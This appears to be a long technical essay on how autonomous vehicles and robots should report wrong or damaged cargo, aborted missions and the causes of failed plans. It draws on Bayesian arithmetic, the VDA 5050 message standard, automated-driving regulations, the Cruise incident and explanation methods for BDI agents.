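An identity scan reads a barcode or radio tag and compares its number with the order. A match confirms the label but not the contents, so the scan will miss the wrong tablets in a correctly labelled carton. The report should distinguish a different number, which is strong evidence of a wrong load, from a failed read, which is mostly evidence of a problem with the label.

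Weighing the load can reveal an item that the packer left out. It works badly when the item is light or when two products weigh about the same, and a gust or a badly zeroed scale can produce a false difference. An extra 400 g on a 1.2 kg parcel is stronger evidence that the cargo is wrong than an extra 20 g, but "weight check failed" doesn't include the size of the difference.

Measuring a carton can show that it is the wrong size, crushed or bulging. This helps little if the pharmacy sends everything in the same standard box.

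A camera can detect a torn corner, a wet patch or an empty tray, but not a cracked vial inside the carton. Glare on plastic wrap can also look like a dent. Photos are most useful in pairs, one taken at loading and one at delivery, because a dent that appears in both was there before the vehicle left.

A shock or temperature log records what the parcel went through, but not its resulting condition. A sharp jolt at 11:42 may have left the vial intact. If the temperature in a box that should stay below 8 °C reaches 12 °C, whether the medicine is still usable depends on the product and on how long it was warm. A logger packed in the carton also covers the time before loading, which one bolted to the drone misses.

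The results in combination can separate five problems:

| Problem | Typical evidence | What the report should request |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong item | The label number differs from the order, and often the weight does too | Swap the load and find the right one |
| Missing item | The label matches but the weight is low, or a photo shows a gap | Open the carton and count |
| Damage before loading | The loading photo already shows it, or the carton's logger recorded a shock before pick-up | Ask the owner whether to send it |
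| Damage in transit | The loading photo shows no damage, and the log has a shock or warm spell during the trip | Ask the owner whether to deliver, hold or return it |
| Sensor error | One check disagrees with the others, or one vehicle flags load after load | Repeat the check with another instrument |

Sometimes the evidence fits two rows. If a vial cracked inside its carton, the carton looks the same from outside whether the vial broke on the packing bench or over the river. The report should then give the cause as unknown and state when the damage must have happened, for example between packing at 10:50 and delivery at 11:52.

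### How a second check changes the odds

Suppose one load in 100 is wrong, and a weight check flags 95% of wrong loads and 3% of right ones. Most of the loads it flags will still be right, because right loads are so much more common. A second check, a label scan, flags 98% of wrong loads and 1% of right ones, and its mistakes are independent of the first check's. For 10,000 loads, the results are:

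| Loads | Wrong | Right | Chance that a load is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All loads | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Weight check flags the load | 95 | 297 | 24% |
| Both checks flag the load | 93 | 3 | 97% |
| Weight check flags it, scan does not | 2 | 294 | 0.6% |

The calculation is shorter in odds. Each flag multiplies the odds that the load is wrong by the rate at which the check flags wrong loads, divided by the rate at which it flags right ones:

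$$\frac{1}{99} \times \frac{0.95}{0.03} \times \frac{0.98}{0.01} \approx 31$$

Odds of 31 to 1 are a probability of about 97%.

The share of loads that are wrong depends on the loading bay. At a bay where one load in 20 is wrong, a load flagged only for its weight has a 62.5% chance of being wrong, so a fixed message such as "probably a false alarm" would be misleading.

The result also depends on the checks being independent. Say a customer asked for a larger pack and the pharmacist supplied it, but nobody updated the order. The load is correct, but neither its weight nor its label matches the record. If half of the scan's 99 false alarms came from outdated records like this, about 51 correct loads would fail both checks instead of three. The chance that a load that fails both checks is wrong would then be about 65%. Before reporting that a load is almost certainly wrong, the software should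 compare it with something other than the order record.

Scanning only the loads that fail the weight check lets about 7 of the 100 wrong loads through. Scanning every load and stopping any that fails either check would catch nearly all the wrong loads, but it would also stop 393 correct loads.

### What to write after each check

At 24%, the report should ask for another check instead of announcing a mistake. It should go to the person standing next to the drone, who can do the check in seconds:

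> Drone 14 is waiting on the pad. Its parcel weighs 1.6 kg, but the order lists 1.2 kg. About three in four parcels with this warning turn out to be the correct ones. Please scan the label. The drone must leave by 11:40 to arrive by noon.

If the scan finds a different number, the report can be much firmer and ask for a correction:

> Drone 14 almost certainly has the wrong parcel. The label number is 4471, but the order is for 4417. The parcel is also 0.4 kg too heavy. Please load 4417 instead. If 4417 is missing, check the vehicle assigned to 4471.

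The last sentence is there because two parcels may have been swapped, in which case a second customer is about to get the wrong one.

If the label matches, the chance of a wrong load falls to 0.6%, which is lower than it was before either check. A status report is then enough:

> Drone 14 has left with parcel 4417. The label matched, but the parcel weighed 0.4 kg more than the weight on the order, so the listed weight may need correcting.

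A pharmacist might still want to open the carton first, since a label scan cannot detect wrong contents. That choice depends on costs as well as odds. Let $p$ be the chance that the load is wrong, $W$ the cost of delivering a wrong load and $H$ the cost of holding any load for inspection. If the inspection always finds the mistake, holding is cheaper on average when

$$pW > H.$$

After the weight flag, this means holding the load if a wrong delivery would be more than about four times as bad as a delay. After a matching scan, it means holding the load only if a wrong delivery would be more than about 156 times as bad. Delivering the wrong printer paper may not be four times as bad as a delay, but delivering the wrong insulin could be more than 156 times as bad. The fleet operator can estimate how bad a delay would be but seldom knows this for a wrong delivery, so the cargo's owner should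 set the rule in advance.

Such a rule also provides a default when a problem appears during the flight and the owner doesn't answer:

> Parcel 4417 has been above 8 °C since 11:31 and is now at 12 °C. The sensor is in the lid, so the medicine may be cooler. The cause is unknown. Should the drone deliver the parcel or bring it back? If you don't answer by 11:45, it will bring the parcel back, following your rule for chilled medicine.

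A vehicle that reports damaged or incorrect cargo could include a photo of the dent or the label so that the recipient can check its conclusion. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) makes a similar suggestion for a rover that changes course because its sensors have detected an obstacle. The rover could send the operator an image of what it took for an obstacle, along with its explanation.

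No published experiment appears to have tested how people respond when a vehicle reports that its cargo is wrong or damaged, so the wording above rests on the arithmetic and on general principles. The nearest studies involve robots that fetch or serve things. *RFM-HRI* (2026) had participants retrieve items with a hospital crash-cart robot, without telling them that it might fail, and then asked how they felt and what they wanted the robot to do about the failure. *The New Frontline*, a University of Central Florida article, describes a study comparing apologies, in which 311 people recruited online read about a restaurant robot that brought the wrong meal. Neither study asked people to decide what to do with a load that might be wrong or damaged, so neither can show whether "three in four turn out to be right" leads to better decisions than "weight check failed".

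### How VDA 5050 represents loads and errors

Mobile robots in factories and warehouses can report cargo problems through VDA 5050, a voluntary message format that lets one fleet control program direct robots from different manufacturers. The German car industry association VDA developed the current version, 3.0.0, *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), with the engineering association VDMA.

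Each robot regularly sends a state message, which can include a list of the loads it is carrying. The list can give each load's identity number (from a barcode or radio tag, for example), type, position on the robot, dimensions and weight in kilograms. An empty list means the robot is carrying nothing, while a robot that cannot detect whether it has a load must omit the list. Software that confuses the two could send a loaded robot to collect another pallet. An empty identity field means the robot can identify loads but hasn't yet identified this one.

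When a robot fails to pick up a load, for example because the station is unexpectedly empty, it marks the action as failed and should also report an error. If another attempt might work, it can mark the action as retriable and wait for fleet control or an operator to order a retry or skip the action.

An error has a type, references to things such as the action or order involved, and one of four levels:

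- WARNING: the robot can carry on, and nobody needs to act immediately.
- URGENT: the robot can carry on, but somebody should act immediately.
- CRITICAL: the robot cannot continue its current order but can accept a new one.
- FATAL: the robot can do neither, and a person has to intervene.

There are also two optional text fields. The errorDescription gives details and possible causes, and the errorHint suggests what to do. Robots can supply both in several languages, which VDA (2026) presents as a new feature of version 3.0. A wrong pallet might produce this error:

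| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| errorType | LOAD_MISMATCH |
| errorLevel | CRITICAL |
| errorReferences | actionId: pick-07; loadId: 4471 |
| errorDescription | The pallet's label number is 4471, but the order is for 4417. The pallet weighs 312 kg; the expected weight is 280 kg. |
| errorHint | Check the label by hand. If the number is 4471, unload the pallet at bay 3 and send a new order for 4417. |

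The format can include a good explanation and a request, but manufacturers have to supply most of the content. LOAD_MISMATCH is an invented type, because none of the 22 predefined types in the standard's table is for wrong or damaged cargo. Manufacturers may add their own types, but another company's fleet control software can't interpret them unless somebody configures it to.

The standard has no field for a load's condition, its temperature or the shocks it has received. It also has no field for how confident a robot is in the load's identity, although robots can report confidence in their own position as a score from 0 to 1. A robot could put "24% likely to be wrong" in the error description for a person to read, but fleet control software would need a custom field to act on the number.

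The four levels also suit cargo problems poorly, because they mainly rank the robot's ability to keep working. A robot carrying a crushed carton can drive normally, which suggests classifying the error as a warning or as urgent, but at either level the robot may go on to deliver the carton. To make it stop and wait, the manufacturer has to classify the error as critical, as if the robot were unable to continue.

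The standard forbids the robot to clear its order because of an error, whatever the error's level. That leaves the decision to fleet control, but no field identifies the cargo's owner or records who may choose between delivery and return. The standard explicitly leaves operators, manufacturers and software providers to divide responsibilities among themselves.

### What recent systems check, and who takes the blame

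An autonomous machine can handle loads well without knowing what they are. *ADAPT* (Huemer, Murschitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a forklift that moves pallets around construction sites. It finds pallets by their shape, using depth measurements alone, and chooses one that is close and accessible. If the forks are too far out of line just before they enter the pallet, it aborts and tries again. These checks show where a pallet is and whether the forks will fit, but not whether it holds the right bricks or whether any are broken.

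When the forklift cannot solve a problem, it stops and signals an error with an LED. A supervisor then works out how serious the problem is and either lets the forklift continue or takes over by remote control. This can work because people are usually on site and can walk over to look. A supervisor several kilometres from a delivery drone would need the photo and the measurements in the report.

Delivery companies also have to settle disputes after the handover. Yadav, Dherange and Shivam (2026) built a team of language-model agents to do this. Their paper, *Project Synapse*, describes a dispute over a meal that a human courier delivered. The restaurant's seal was unbroken, but the drink had spilled inside the bag. The system asked the customer for photos of the spill and the sealed bag, and the courier for a photo of the bag in the carrier. It also asked both whether the seal had been intact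 at handover, and both said yes. It refunded the customer and cleared the courier after concluding that the restaurant had packed the drink badly.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. An intact seal shows that nobody opened the bag, but a courier can tip over a sealed bag. A tilt or shock log would have helped distinguish bad packing from rough handling, and a delivery vehicle could record one automatically. The system also worked from text descriptions instead of examining the photos. Other language models gave its plans an average score of 0.73 out of 1 across 30 simulated disputes and disruptions, which is little evidence that it assigns blame correctly.

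A driverless vehicle has no courier to take photos or answer questions, so it has to collect its own evidence during the job: the label scan, the weight, photos at loading and delivery, and the log in between. This could also spare the customer some work. CX Today's *When Customer Service Doesn't Go Swimmingly*, a trade-press comment on an Amazon drone delivery that went wrong, argues that someone whose parcel lands in a pool shouldn't have to get past a chatbot, upload three photos and wait days for a reply.

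Who pays for damage depends on the contract and the law, so the vehicle should report times and measurements without assigning blame. "The vehicle recorded a sharp jolt at 11:42, during landing" is useful to everyone involved, whereas "the sender packed this badly" is a guess that favours the vehicle's operator. The operator controls the log and may be at fault. Sending the cargo's owner a copy at delivery, before anyone has complained, makes it harder to alter the log later without the owner noticing.

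## What must it report when it aborts the mission?

When a vehicle aborts, it leaves an unfinished job and a machine in a place nobody planned for. A drone that lands early or a car that stops in traffic may have done exactly what its designers intended. People still have to finish the job, recover the vehicle and keep others from running into it. An abort report therefore has to settle seven points:

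1. what the vehicle completed;
2. what it did not complete;
3. where it is and what condition it is in;
4. what hazard it creates there;
5. whether it can resume, and what would have to change first;
6. who is in charge of it now;
7. what that person must do, and by when.

The vehicle should report the cause under the fifth point, because the cause affects whether it can continue. A car that stopped for fog can continue when the fog lifts, but not if its steering motor has failed.

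The first two points are easy to neglect because "mission aborted" sounds like a complete report. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an aid drone that drops supplies at several places in one flight. If it aborts after the second of four drops, a dispatcher who reads only "aborted" may send all four loads again, or assume that the first two villages got nothing. The researchers list goals achieved, goals remaining, fuel and available landing sites among the things a drone might weigh when it replans, so a drone built that way would already have most of the information for the report.

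### An underwater vehicle that surfaces early

Suppose an underwater vehicle is surveying a cable route in 20 parallel lines. At 13:52, halfway along line 14, a sensor detects water in the battery housing. The vehicle drops a weight and rises. It has almost no bandwidth on the way up, so it can send only a short acoustic code that means "abort, leak, surfacing at 14:05". At the surface, it can use satellite positioning and radio.

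The vehicle then drifts north-east at about 0.5 metres per second. A shipping lane lies 1.8 km away in that direction, and the recovery boat needs 90 minutes. In that time the vehicle will drift

$$0.5 \text{ m/s} \times 5{,}400 \text{ s} = 2.7 \text{ km},$$

so it will enter the lane at about 15:05, half an hour before the boat arrives. An error of 0.1 m/s in the drift speed would put the vehicle 540 m from where the crew expect it. A position without a time and a drift estimate would send the boat to an empty patch of sea.

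> Vehicle 3 has abandoned its survey because of a leak in the battery housing. It surfaced at 14:05 (position attached) and is drifting north-east at about 0.5 m/s. It will enter the shipping lane at about 15:05. It cannot dive or use its motors. Lines 1–13 of 20 are complete; the data is on board. Please warn the port's traffic control now and confirm that you have taken charge. Wet batteries can catch fire, so check their temperature before lifting the vehicle aboard.

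The request for confirmation matters because nobody could control the vehicle while it was under water, and nobody is in charge of it until someone answers. The vehicle may also fail to surface, in which case no message arrives. The crew therefore need a timetable of expected contacts, so that they treat a missed one as a warning.

### A driverless car that stops in a lane

A car that cannot go on must reach a minimal risk condition, usually by stopping. The UN's new rules use "mitigated risk condition" for much the same thing. The manoeuvre that gets the car there is the minimal risk manoeuvre. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) examine what happens after this manoeuvre for privately owned cars that drive themselves on approved roads.

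The minimal risk condition is the least risky one the car could reach at that moment, and it may still be dangerous. A driver doing 110 km/h on a motorway who first sees a stationary car from 200 metres away has about six and a half seconds to react, compared with more than fourteen at 50 km/h. Kröger and Brettin rank a motorway lane as the worst place to stop and a hard shoulder as usually the least bad, although even a shoulder may become unsafe as traffic changes.

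A remote operator helping a car in the right-hand lane might need this:

> Car 22 stopped in the right-hand lane of the A4 at 08:12, after one of its two power supplies failed. One passenger is aboard. The steering and brakes will work on the second supply for an estimated 25 minutes. The hazard lights are on. A recovery truck is 40 minutes away. The hard shoulder is clear for 80 metres ahead, but the car will not move without your approval. Please decide now whether to move the car to the shoulder.

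The passenger instead needs to know why the car has stopped, whether to stay inside, that a person has been alerted, and how the journey will continue. "Please keep your seat belt on and the doors closed" is more urgent than details about the power supply. Police who arrive at the car need to know whether it might start moving, how to prevent that, and how to reach the operator.

### What triggers the stop

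Kröger and Brettin compiled nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre from outside sources and their own experience, but they don't claim the list is complete. They sort the reasons by how they relate to the car's operational design domain, the roads, weather and other conditions it was built for. The right-hand column below adds what an operator would want to know for each group.

| Reason for stopping | Examples | What the operator needs to know |
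|---|---|---|
| Failure within the design domain | Collision, hardware or software fault, power failure, lost radio link, flash ice, fog, roadworks with special signals | Which part failed or what changed, and do steering and braking still work? |
| Limit of the design domain | Unreliable sensor data, wrong signs or markings, leaving the domain when no driver takes over | Is the car back within its limits, and will it soon cross them again? |
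| Something the designers did not consider | Hazards worse than they assumed, unforeseen combinations of events, misbehaving occupants | What did the sensors record, given that the software may have misclassified it? |

The third group is the hardest to report because a car has no fault code for an event its designers never imagined. Software that must choose a code will choose a wrong one. It is better for the car to report that the cause is unknown and attach pictures than to give a confident label.

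### Why it is hard to leave again

European Union rules let a fully automated vehicle leave its minimal risk condition only after the car's self-checks, a human operator, or both confirm that the cause has gone. ISO 23793-1, an international standard from 2024, always requires human interaction. Kröger and Brettin found little further detail in the regulations or safety standards, and nothing on what to do when the cause persists, as it does for the car with one dead power supply.

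The operator can return the car to traffic, leave it where it is, or let it "limp" slowly to a better place. Moving the car has its own dangers. The radio link may drop halfway, the fault may make the car swerve into a faster lane, and drivers who are used to the car being stationary may not expect it to set off.

Kröger and Brettin put no real values on these risks, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose the chance of being hit is $s$ per minute in the lane and $h$ per minute on the shoulder, and the move itself causes a crash with probability $m$. If recovery takes $T$ minutes, moving is safer when

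$$(s - h)\,T > m.$$

With $s$ = 0.1%, $h$ = 0.005% and $m$ = 0.5%, moving is safer if the truck is more than about five minutes away. If the fault affects the steering and raises $m$ to 5%, the threshold rises to about 53 minutes, so a car that expects a truck in 40 minutes should stay where it is. The report above includes a diagnosis and an arrival time because the operator can't make this comparison without them.

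The operator may also find it hard to judge well. Most of the evidence about the car's condition comes from the car itself, and may be wrong if the car is damaged. The work is monotonous but can suddenly become demanding, and one person may have to watch several vehicles. Kröger and Brettin think errors are likely, though less so with experience. They also say an operator may have to choose between two unacceptable options, and suggest that cars perhaps shouldn't drive in places where a minimal risk manoeuvre would leave them in an unacceptable position.

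Their evidence is thin. They worked through five of the triggers as "scenario trees", chains of yes-or-no questions, in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants. They observed no operators and measured no error rates. But the regulatory gap they identify doesn't depend on the sessions, since anyone can check it against the texts.

### UN rules that are not yet binding

In June 2026 a UN vehicle standards forum approved its first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two versions. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 takes effect only through national law. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, describes that process. UN Regulation No. 185, under which countries would recognise each other's vehicle approvals,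 is still a draft. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months' notice to object. The regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the car-security vendor Autocrypt, the rules distinguish systems that need a person ready to take over from those that don't. A system that needs a person must ask them to take over, and bring the car to a mitigated risk condition if nobody responds. Both kinds must record data around safety-related events. The manufacturer has separate duties. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a collection of the forum's session reports, the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management and on monitoring and reporting in service than on pass/fail tests.

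The reportable events include a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when one was necessary. But SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment from the engineering association, points out that the text requires no report if a car reaches that condition by stopping in an unsafe location, or if it comes into conflict with other traffic on the way there. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, a working group then removed provisions about the stopping place from its draft guidance in July, and put off the question of what to do when that place contributes to a later collision.

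For the next phase, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have proposed that cars notify the user promptly when they break off a handover, and give the reason. They also want cars to combine a visual signal with sound or vibration during the handover, and to make the signals stronger if the person doesn't respond. None of this is legally required yet.

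### Duties in force now

The rules in force mostly cover crashes and injuries, and mostly bind companies. The table draws on Germany's Road Traffic Act, NHTSA's 2026 account of its crash-reporting order, California's Assembly Bill 1777, and US and EU drone rules.

| Rule | What the vehicle must signal | What people must report or do | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, driverless vehicles | Hazard lights at the stop; its functional status and proposed manoeuvres, to the technical supervisor | The supervisor contacts the occupants and takes steps to protect traffic | Immediately |
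| US federal order, driverless cars | Nothing under this order | The company reports to NHTSA any crash with a death, a hospital transport, an airbag deployment or a struck pedestrian or other vulnerable road user | Five days after the company learns of it |
| California, driverless cars | A two-way voice link between emergency responders and a remote operator | The company directs its cars away from an area that emergency officials have closed | Two minutes |
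| US, small drones under Part 107 | Position, time and emergency status, for drones with standard Remote ID (a radio broadcast) | The pilot reports to the aviation regulator any serious injury, loss of consciousness, or damage above $500 to other property | Ten days |
| EU, drones that need no certificate or declaration | Remote identification, for many classes of drone | The operator reports a death, a serious injury, or an occurrence involving a crewed aircraft | 72 hours |

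Germany comes closest to regulating the abort report itself. Under German law, the technical supervisor is a qualified person who can switch the driving system off or approve a manoeuvre from a distance. When a car enters its minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the people inside at once, whether or not there has been a crash. The vehicle's keeper must store data about events such as the supervisor's interventions and give it to the federal motor transport authority on request.

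Kröger and Brettin explain that, under German and Swiss rules, the operator gets a stopped car moving again by checking the manoeuvres it proposes and accepting or selecting one. In Germany, the operator must propose an alternative if the stationary car requests one. In Switzerland, only a driver at the scene may move a car that cannot move itself. An abort report in either country should therefore include the proposed manoeuvres as well as the fault.

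The American order applies only to crashes in which the driving system was engaged at the time or within the preceding 30 seconds. A car that blocks a lane for an hour without being hit produces no federal crash report. If its system shuts down after the stop and a lorry hits the car a minute later, that crash may fall outside the 30 seconds. The British government raised a similar question about the UN rules in September 2026, asking whether the driving system should be deactivated after such a stop and what the car must then record.

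Since July 2026, California has also required driverless fleets to run a telephone line for emergency officials and allowed police to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a car breaks a traffic law. Since 2014, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has collected collision reports from companies testing there, originally due within ten days.

The drone rules show the same pattern. If the pharmacy's drone turns back or lands safely in a field, Part 107 requires no accident report. A pilot who breaks one of its flight rules in an emergency has to explain in writing only if the regulator asks. None of the rules in the table entitles the customer waiting for the medicine to a message. Whether the customer has that right depends on the delivery contract.

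### Cruise's incomplete account

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after some collisions, and dragged her about six metres.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for the two companies and published its report in January 2024. Engineers working with the firm found that the car had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so it moved out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. This is a severe example of the danger of leaving a first stop for a supposedly safer one. Because the software had misclassified the crash, even a complete status report from the car would have been misleading about the cause.

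Cruise's staff had information that the car lacked. Quinn Emanuel found that many employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. At the meetings, Cruise staff played a video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but did not mention the dragging aloud. The company's first written report to NHTSA covered the impact but also left out the dragging.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports, and that November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine. The federal deadline at the time was one day. Short deadlines produce gaps in reports, but they don't excuse leaving out the worst thing a company knows, and the company can list what it has not yet established.

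An abort report needs to cover every movement up to the vehicle's final position, including the ones it made to reach safety. A report that ends at the first stop would make the same omission.

### What crash narratives do and do not establish

Companies write the narratives that accompany US federal crash reports. A narrative shows that the company reported a crash and how the company described it. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to classify the narratives by crash type and compared the results with other fields on the same forms to find out what other claims the narratives can support. The full set covers 2,450 crashes between 2021 and 2026.

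Many narratives omit facts that the company entered elsewhere. They left out the injury in at least 18 of 241 injury crashes, the airbag deployment in at least 20 of 112 crashes that had one, and the police in at least 237 of 512 crashes where the company named a police agency on the form. These are minimums because Jang looked for omissions only among crashes that the model had classified as too minor to need a police report.

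The wording also affects who appears responsible. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points indicated that the driverless car had struck the other party. The model reached that conclusion from the narrative in only seven, even though it was told to go by the points of contact. Jang attributes the mismatch to the operators' framing. Some of the mismatch may be the model's error, but a human investigator who reads only the narrative faces the same framing.

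The reports include 791 crashes in which only the driverless vehicle was towed, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle was. According to Jang, fleets tow any car that can't resume driving itself, damaged or not, so many of these tows followed an aborted trip rather than a severe crash. A "could not resume" field would distinguish the two. NHTSA has also found that companies misclassified the type of automation in earlier reports, and is working with them on corrections.

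Taken together, the narratives can show how the mix of crash types differs between driverless and human-driven cars. Between 2021 and 2024, crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, at 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share under Jang's main definition. Finding out whether driverless cars crash more or less often requires the distance they drove. The mix also can't show how often they abort, because aborts without a crash aren't in the data.

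### Waymo's cars in a construction closure

On 5 November 2026, three cars operated by Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Six days later, California's DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department acted because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones despite earlier corrective measures and restrictions, and because one had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280.

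Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit on Route 101, and paused its freeway service in other states while it evaluated the cars' performance. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the company's second such halt in 2026.

The Route 101 incident involved no collision, so it did not meet the federal order's test for a five-day report. A regulator that relied on crash filings would have learned nothing from it. The DMV acted on a pattern of driving errors, which is a good argument for collecting reports of incidents that end without contact.

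A vehicle also can't report a problem it doesn't recognise. Roadworks with special signals are on Kröger and Brettin's list of reasons to stop, but a car that fails to recognise the closure will carry on and log a normal trip. Some of their scenario trees ended this way, with a car breaking traffic rules or driving in conditions it wasn't designed for, which led them to ask whether somebody should monitor the vehicles continuously from outside. In a construction zone, the road crew could simply report the problem, if they have a number to call and someone at the company can stop the next car.

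### What IEEE 7001 would add

IEEE 7001, which Winfield and colleagues described as a draft, is now a published standard, but it remains voluntary. It has a separate transparency scale for each group of people, so a company can choose a high level for investigators and a low one for bystanders. This suits an abort, where the groups need different information at different times.

Level 5 of their scale, which is above the levels where users can ask the vehicle questions, gives explanations continuously and adapts them to the person. A passenger in a car stopped on a motorway shouldn't have to find the right button, so the car should provide something close to level 5 when it aborts the mission, even if it otherwise offers much less.

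Japan has proposed a lamp under the UN rules to help bystanders recognise an autonomous vehicle, citing surveys in four countries in which about 70% of respondents supported making automated driving visible from outside. Police could see from such a lamp that there may be no driver to talk to, but it would not help them work out whether the car is about to move.

A level 2 log would show investigators that the Cruise car stopped and then moved again. A level 3 log would also show that the car decided to pull over, and a level 4 log would add that it made this decision because it had mistakenly classified the crash as a side impact.

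## How does a vehicle work out why its plan failed?

A report can include a cause only if some software has worked it out. Suppose the delivery drone that met a headwind on its way to the customer got no reply from its supervisor about the pad at Mill Lane, so it turned back at 11:39. It was 5.2 km from base, with the parcel on board and 76% of its charge left. The supervisor then asks why it turned back.

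The software chose to turn back because the drone would have landed with about 48 Wh after delivering, and the operator requires 120 Wh. The energy shortfall also needs explaining, and its cause was a headwind. The reason for turning back is somewhere in the software, but the drone can learn about the headwind only from its sensors. With an airspeed sensor, it can find the headwind by comparing its airspeed with its ground speed. Without one, a headwind looks much like a loose cargo door that adds drag, because in both cases the drone draws its usual power and covers less ground.

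Engineers have four main ways to find these answers. They differ in how faithful the result is and in what they produce when the airspeed sensor is missing.

### Reading reasons from the vehicle's own goals

Some autonomous vehicles run on belief-desire-intention (BDI) software, which stores what it takes to be true, what it is meant to achieve and which plan it is following. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, represents such software as a goal-plan tree. Each goal branches into smaller goals and finally into actions. Under some goals the software carries out every branch, and under others it picks one. Part of the drone's tree might look like this:

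- Complete job 4417 (both steps, in order)
  - Load the parcel (requires a matching label)
  - Finish the flight (choose one)
    - Deliver, then fly home (if the drone would land with at least 120 Wh)
    - Deliver, then land at Mill Lane (if someone has confirmed that the pad is free)
    - Save the parcel for another vehicle (both steps, in order)
      - Reach the ground (choose one)
        - Fly to base (if the drone can get there with its reserve)
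        - Land in the nearest field (if the ground is clear)
      - Hand over the parcel

To answer "why did you fly to base?", Winikoff's algorithm starts at that action and climbs the tree, collecting three kinds of reason. Desires are the goals above the action. The algorithm leaves out choice points such as "finish the flight" because the option chosen there is more informative. Beliefs are the conditions that made the action possible, plus the failed conditions that ruled out other options. Valuings are preferences for the chosen option over others that were available but ranked lower. For the drone, this gives seven reasons.

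The algorithm uses a foil to decide what to leave out of the explanation. It finds the point where the paths to the actual action and the foil separate, and drops the goals and choices above that point because they apply equally to both. It also drops the conditions for earlier actions, on the assumption that someone who asks about the flight to base had no objection to how the drone was loaded. The table shows what remains with two different foils.

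| Reason for flying to base | Kind | "Why not land in the field?" | "Why not deliver and fly home?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone has to complete job 4417 | Desire | – | – |
| It has to save the parcel for another vehicle | Desire | – | Kept |
| The parcel's label matched | Belief | – | – |
| The drone can reach base with its reserve | Belief | Kept | Kept |
| It would land with less than 120 Wh after delivering and flying home | Belief | – | Kept |
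| Nobody has confirmed the pad at Mill Lane | Belief | – | Kept |
| Base is preferable to a field | Valuing | Kept | Kept |

For the second question, the algorithm removes only two reasons because the foil branches off near the top of the tree. The answer still mentions the field and Mill Lane, which the supervisor didn't ask about. If the supervisor names no foil, the algorithm includes every reason it would keep for at least one possible foil. Here, those are the same five reasons.

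Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees of at least 20 nodes and compared the lengths of full and contrastive explanations for every action and each of its possible foils. Once the full explanation had more than about ten reasons, the median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length while the full ones kept growing. This is useful for a vehicle with hundreds of goals, but Winikoff only counted the reasons and did not check whether the contrastive explanations kept the right ones.

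It is safer to let the person name the foil than to have the software guess it, because the wrong foil can leave useful information out of the explanation. In one of Winikoff's examples, a rescue drone with a low battery heads for a charging station. The full explanation includes the low battery. With "charging the battery" as the foil, the explanation includes only the fact that the drone was not at the charging station. People in Winikoff's survey preferred the full version. The pharmacy's supervisor could have the same problem. If the software guesses that the foil is landing in the field, the supervisor learns that the drone could reach base and that base is better than a field, but learns nothing about energy.

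These reasons are faithful if the vehicle uses the tree to choose its actions, because the conditions in the explanation are the ones that decided the action. But they explain only the decision. No branch of this tree checks for wind, so the drone gives the same seven reasons with or without an airspeed sensor. Engineers could add a branch for headwinds, but they can add branches only for causes they have thought of. Each condition is also either true or false, so the drone can't report that something is probably true. If a loose plug makes the battery gauge read low, the drone will report a low battery.

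### Keeping a trace that people can question

A goal-plan tree doesn't store the readings behind each belief, but a decision trace can. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, a paper dated October 2022, sets out a design for one. A BDI program makes the high-level decisions. Next to it, a component called the Explainer stores the raw sensor readings, the beliefs that the program derived from them, and the plan that each belief triggered. Other parts of the vehicle may exchange data directly only if they send a copy to this central pair. The drone's trace might contain:

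| Time | Reading or event | Belief | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:37 | Airspeed 56 km/h, ground speed 36 km/h | There is a headwind of 20 km/h | Recalculate energy use |
| 11:37 | 488 Wh left, use of 28 Wh/km | Delivering first would leave about 48 Wh at landing | Rule out delivering and flying home |
| 11:39 | No reply from the supervisor | The pad at Mill Lane is unconfirmed | Return to base |

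To answer a question, the Explainer traces the entries back from the action to the readings. This gives both the reason for the decision and the headwind that led to it.

The architecture's worked example is a rover that inspects a nuclear waste store. It measures radiation at a series of waypoints and must stay away from the storage drums. On the way from waypoint A to waypoint B, its sensors detect an obstacle, so it goes to waypoint C instead. If the operator asks why it chose C over B, the Explainer can connect the sensor reading to the rover's belief that an obstacle was there, and that belief to the rule against collisions.

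The Explainer can also answer questions about things the rover hasn't done. Suppose a nuclear inspector asks why the rover can't go to waypoint X. The Explainer runs "go to waypoint X" through the decision-making program without moving the rover. The plan fails because X is too close to a drum, and the Explainer gives that failed check as the answer. An inspector could try many forbidden instructions this way before the rover enters the building.

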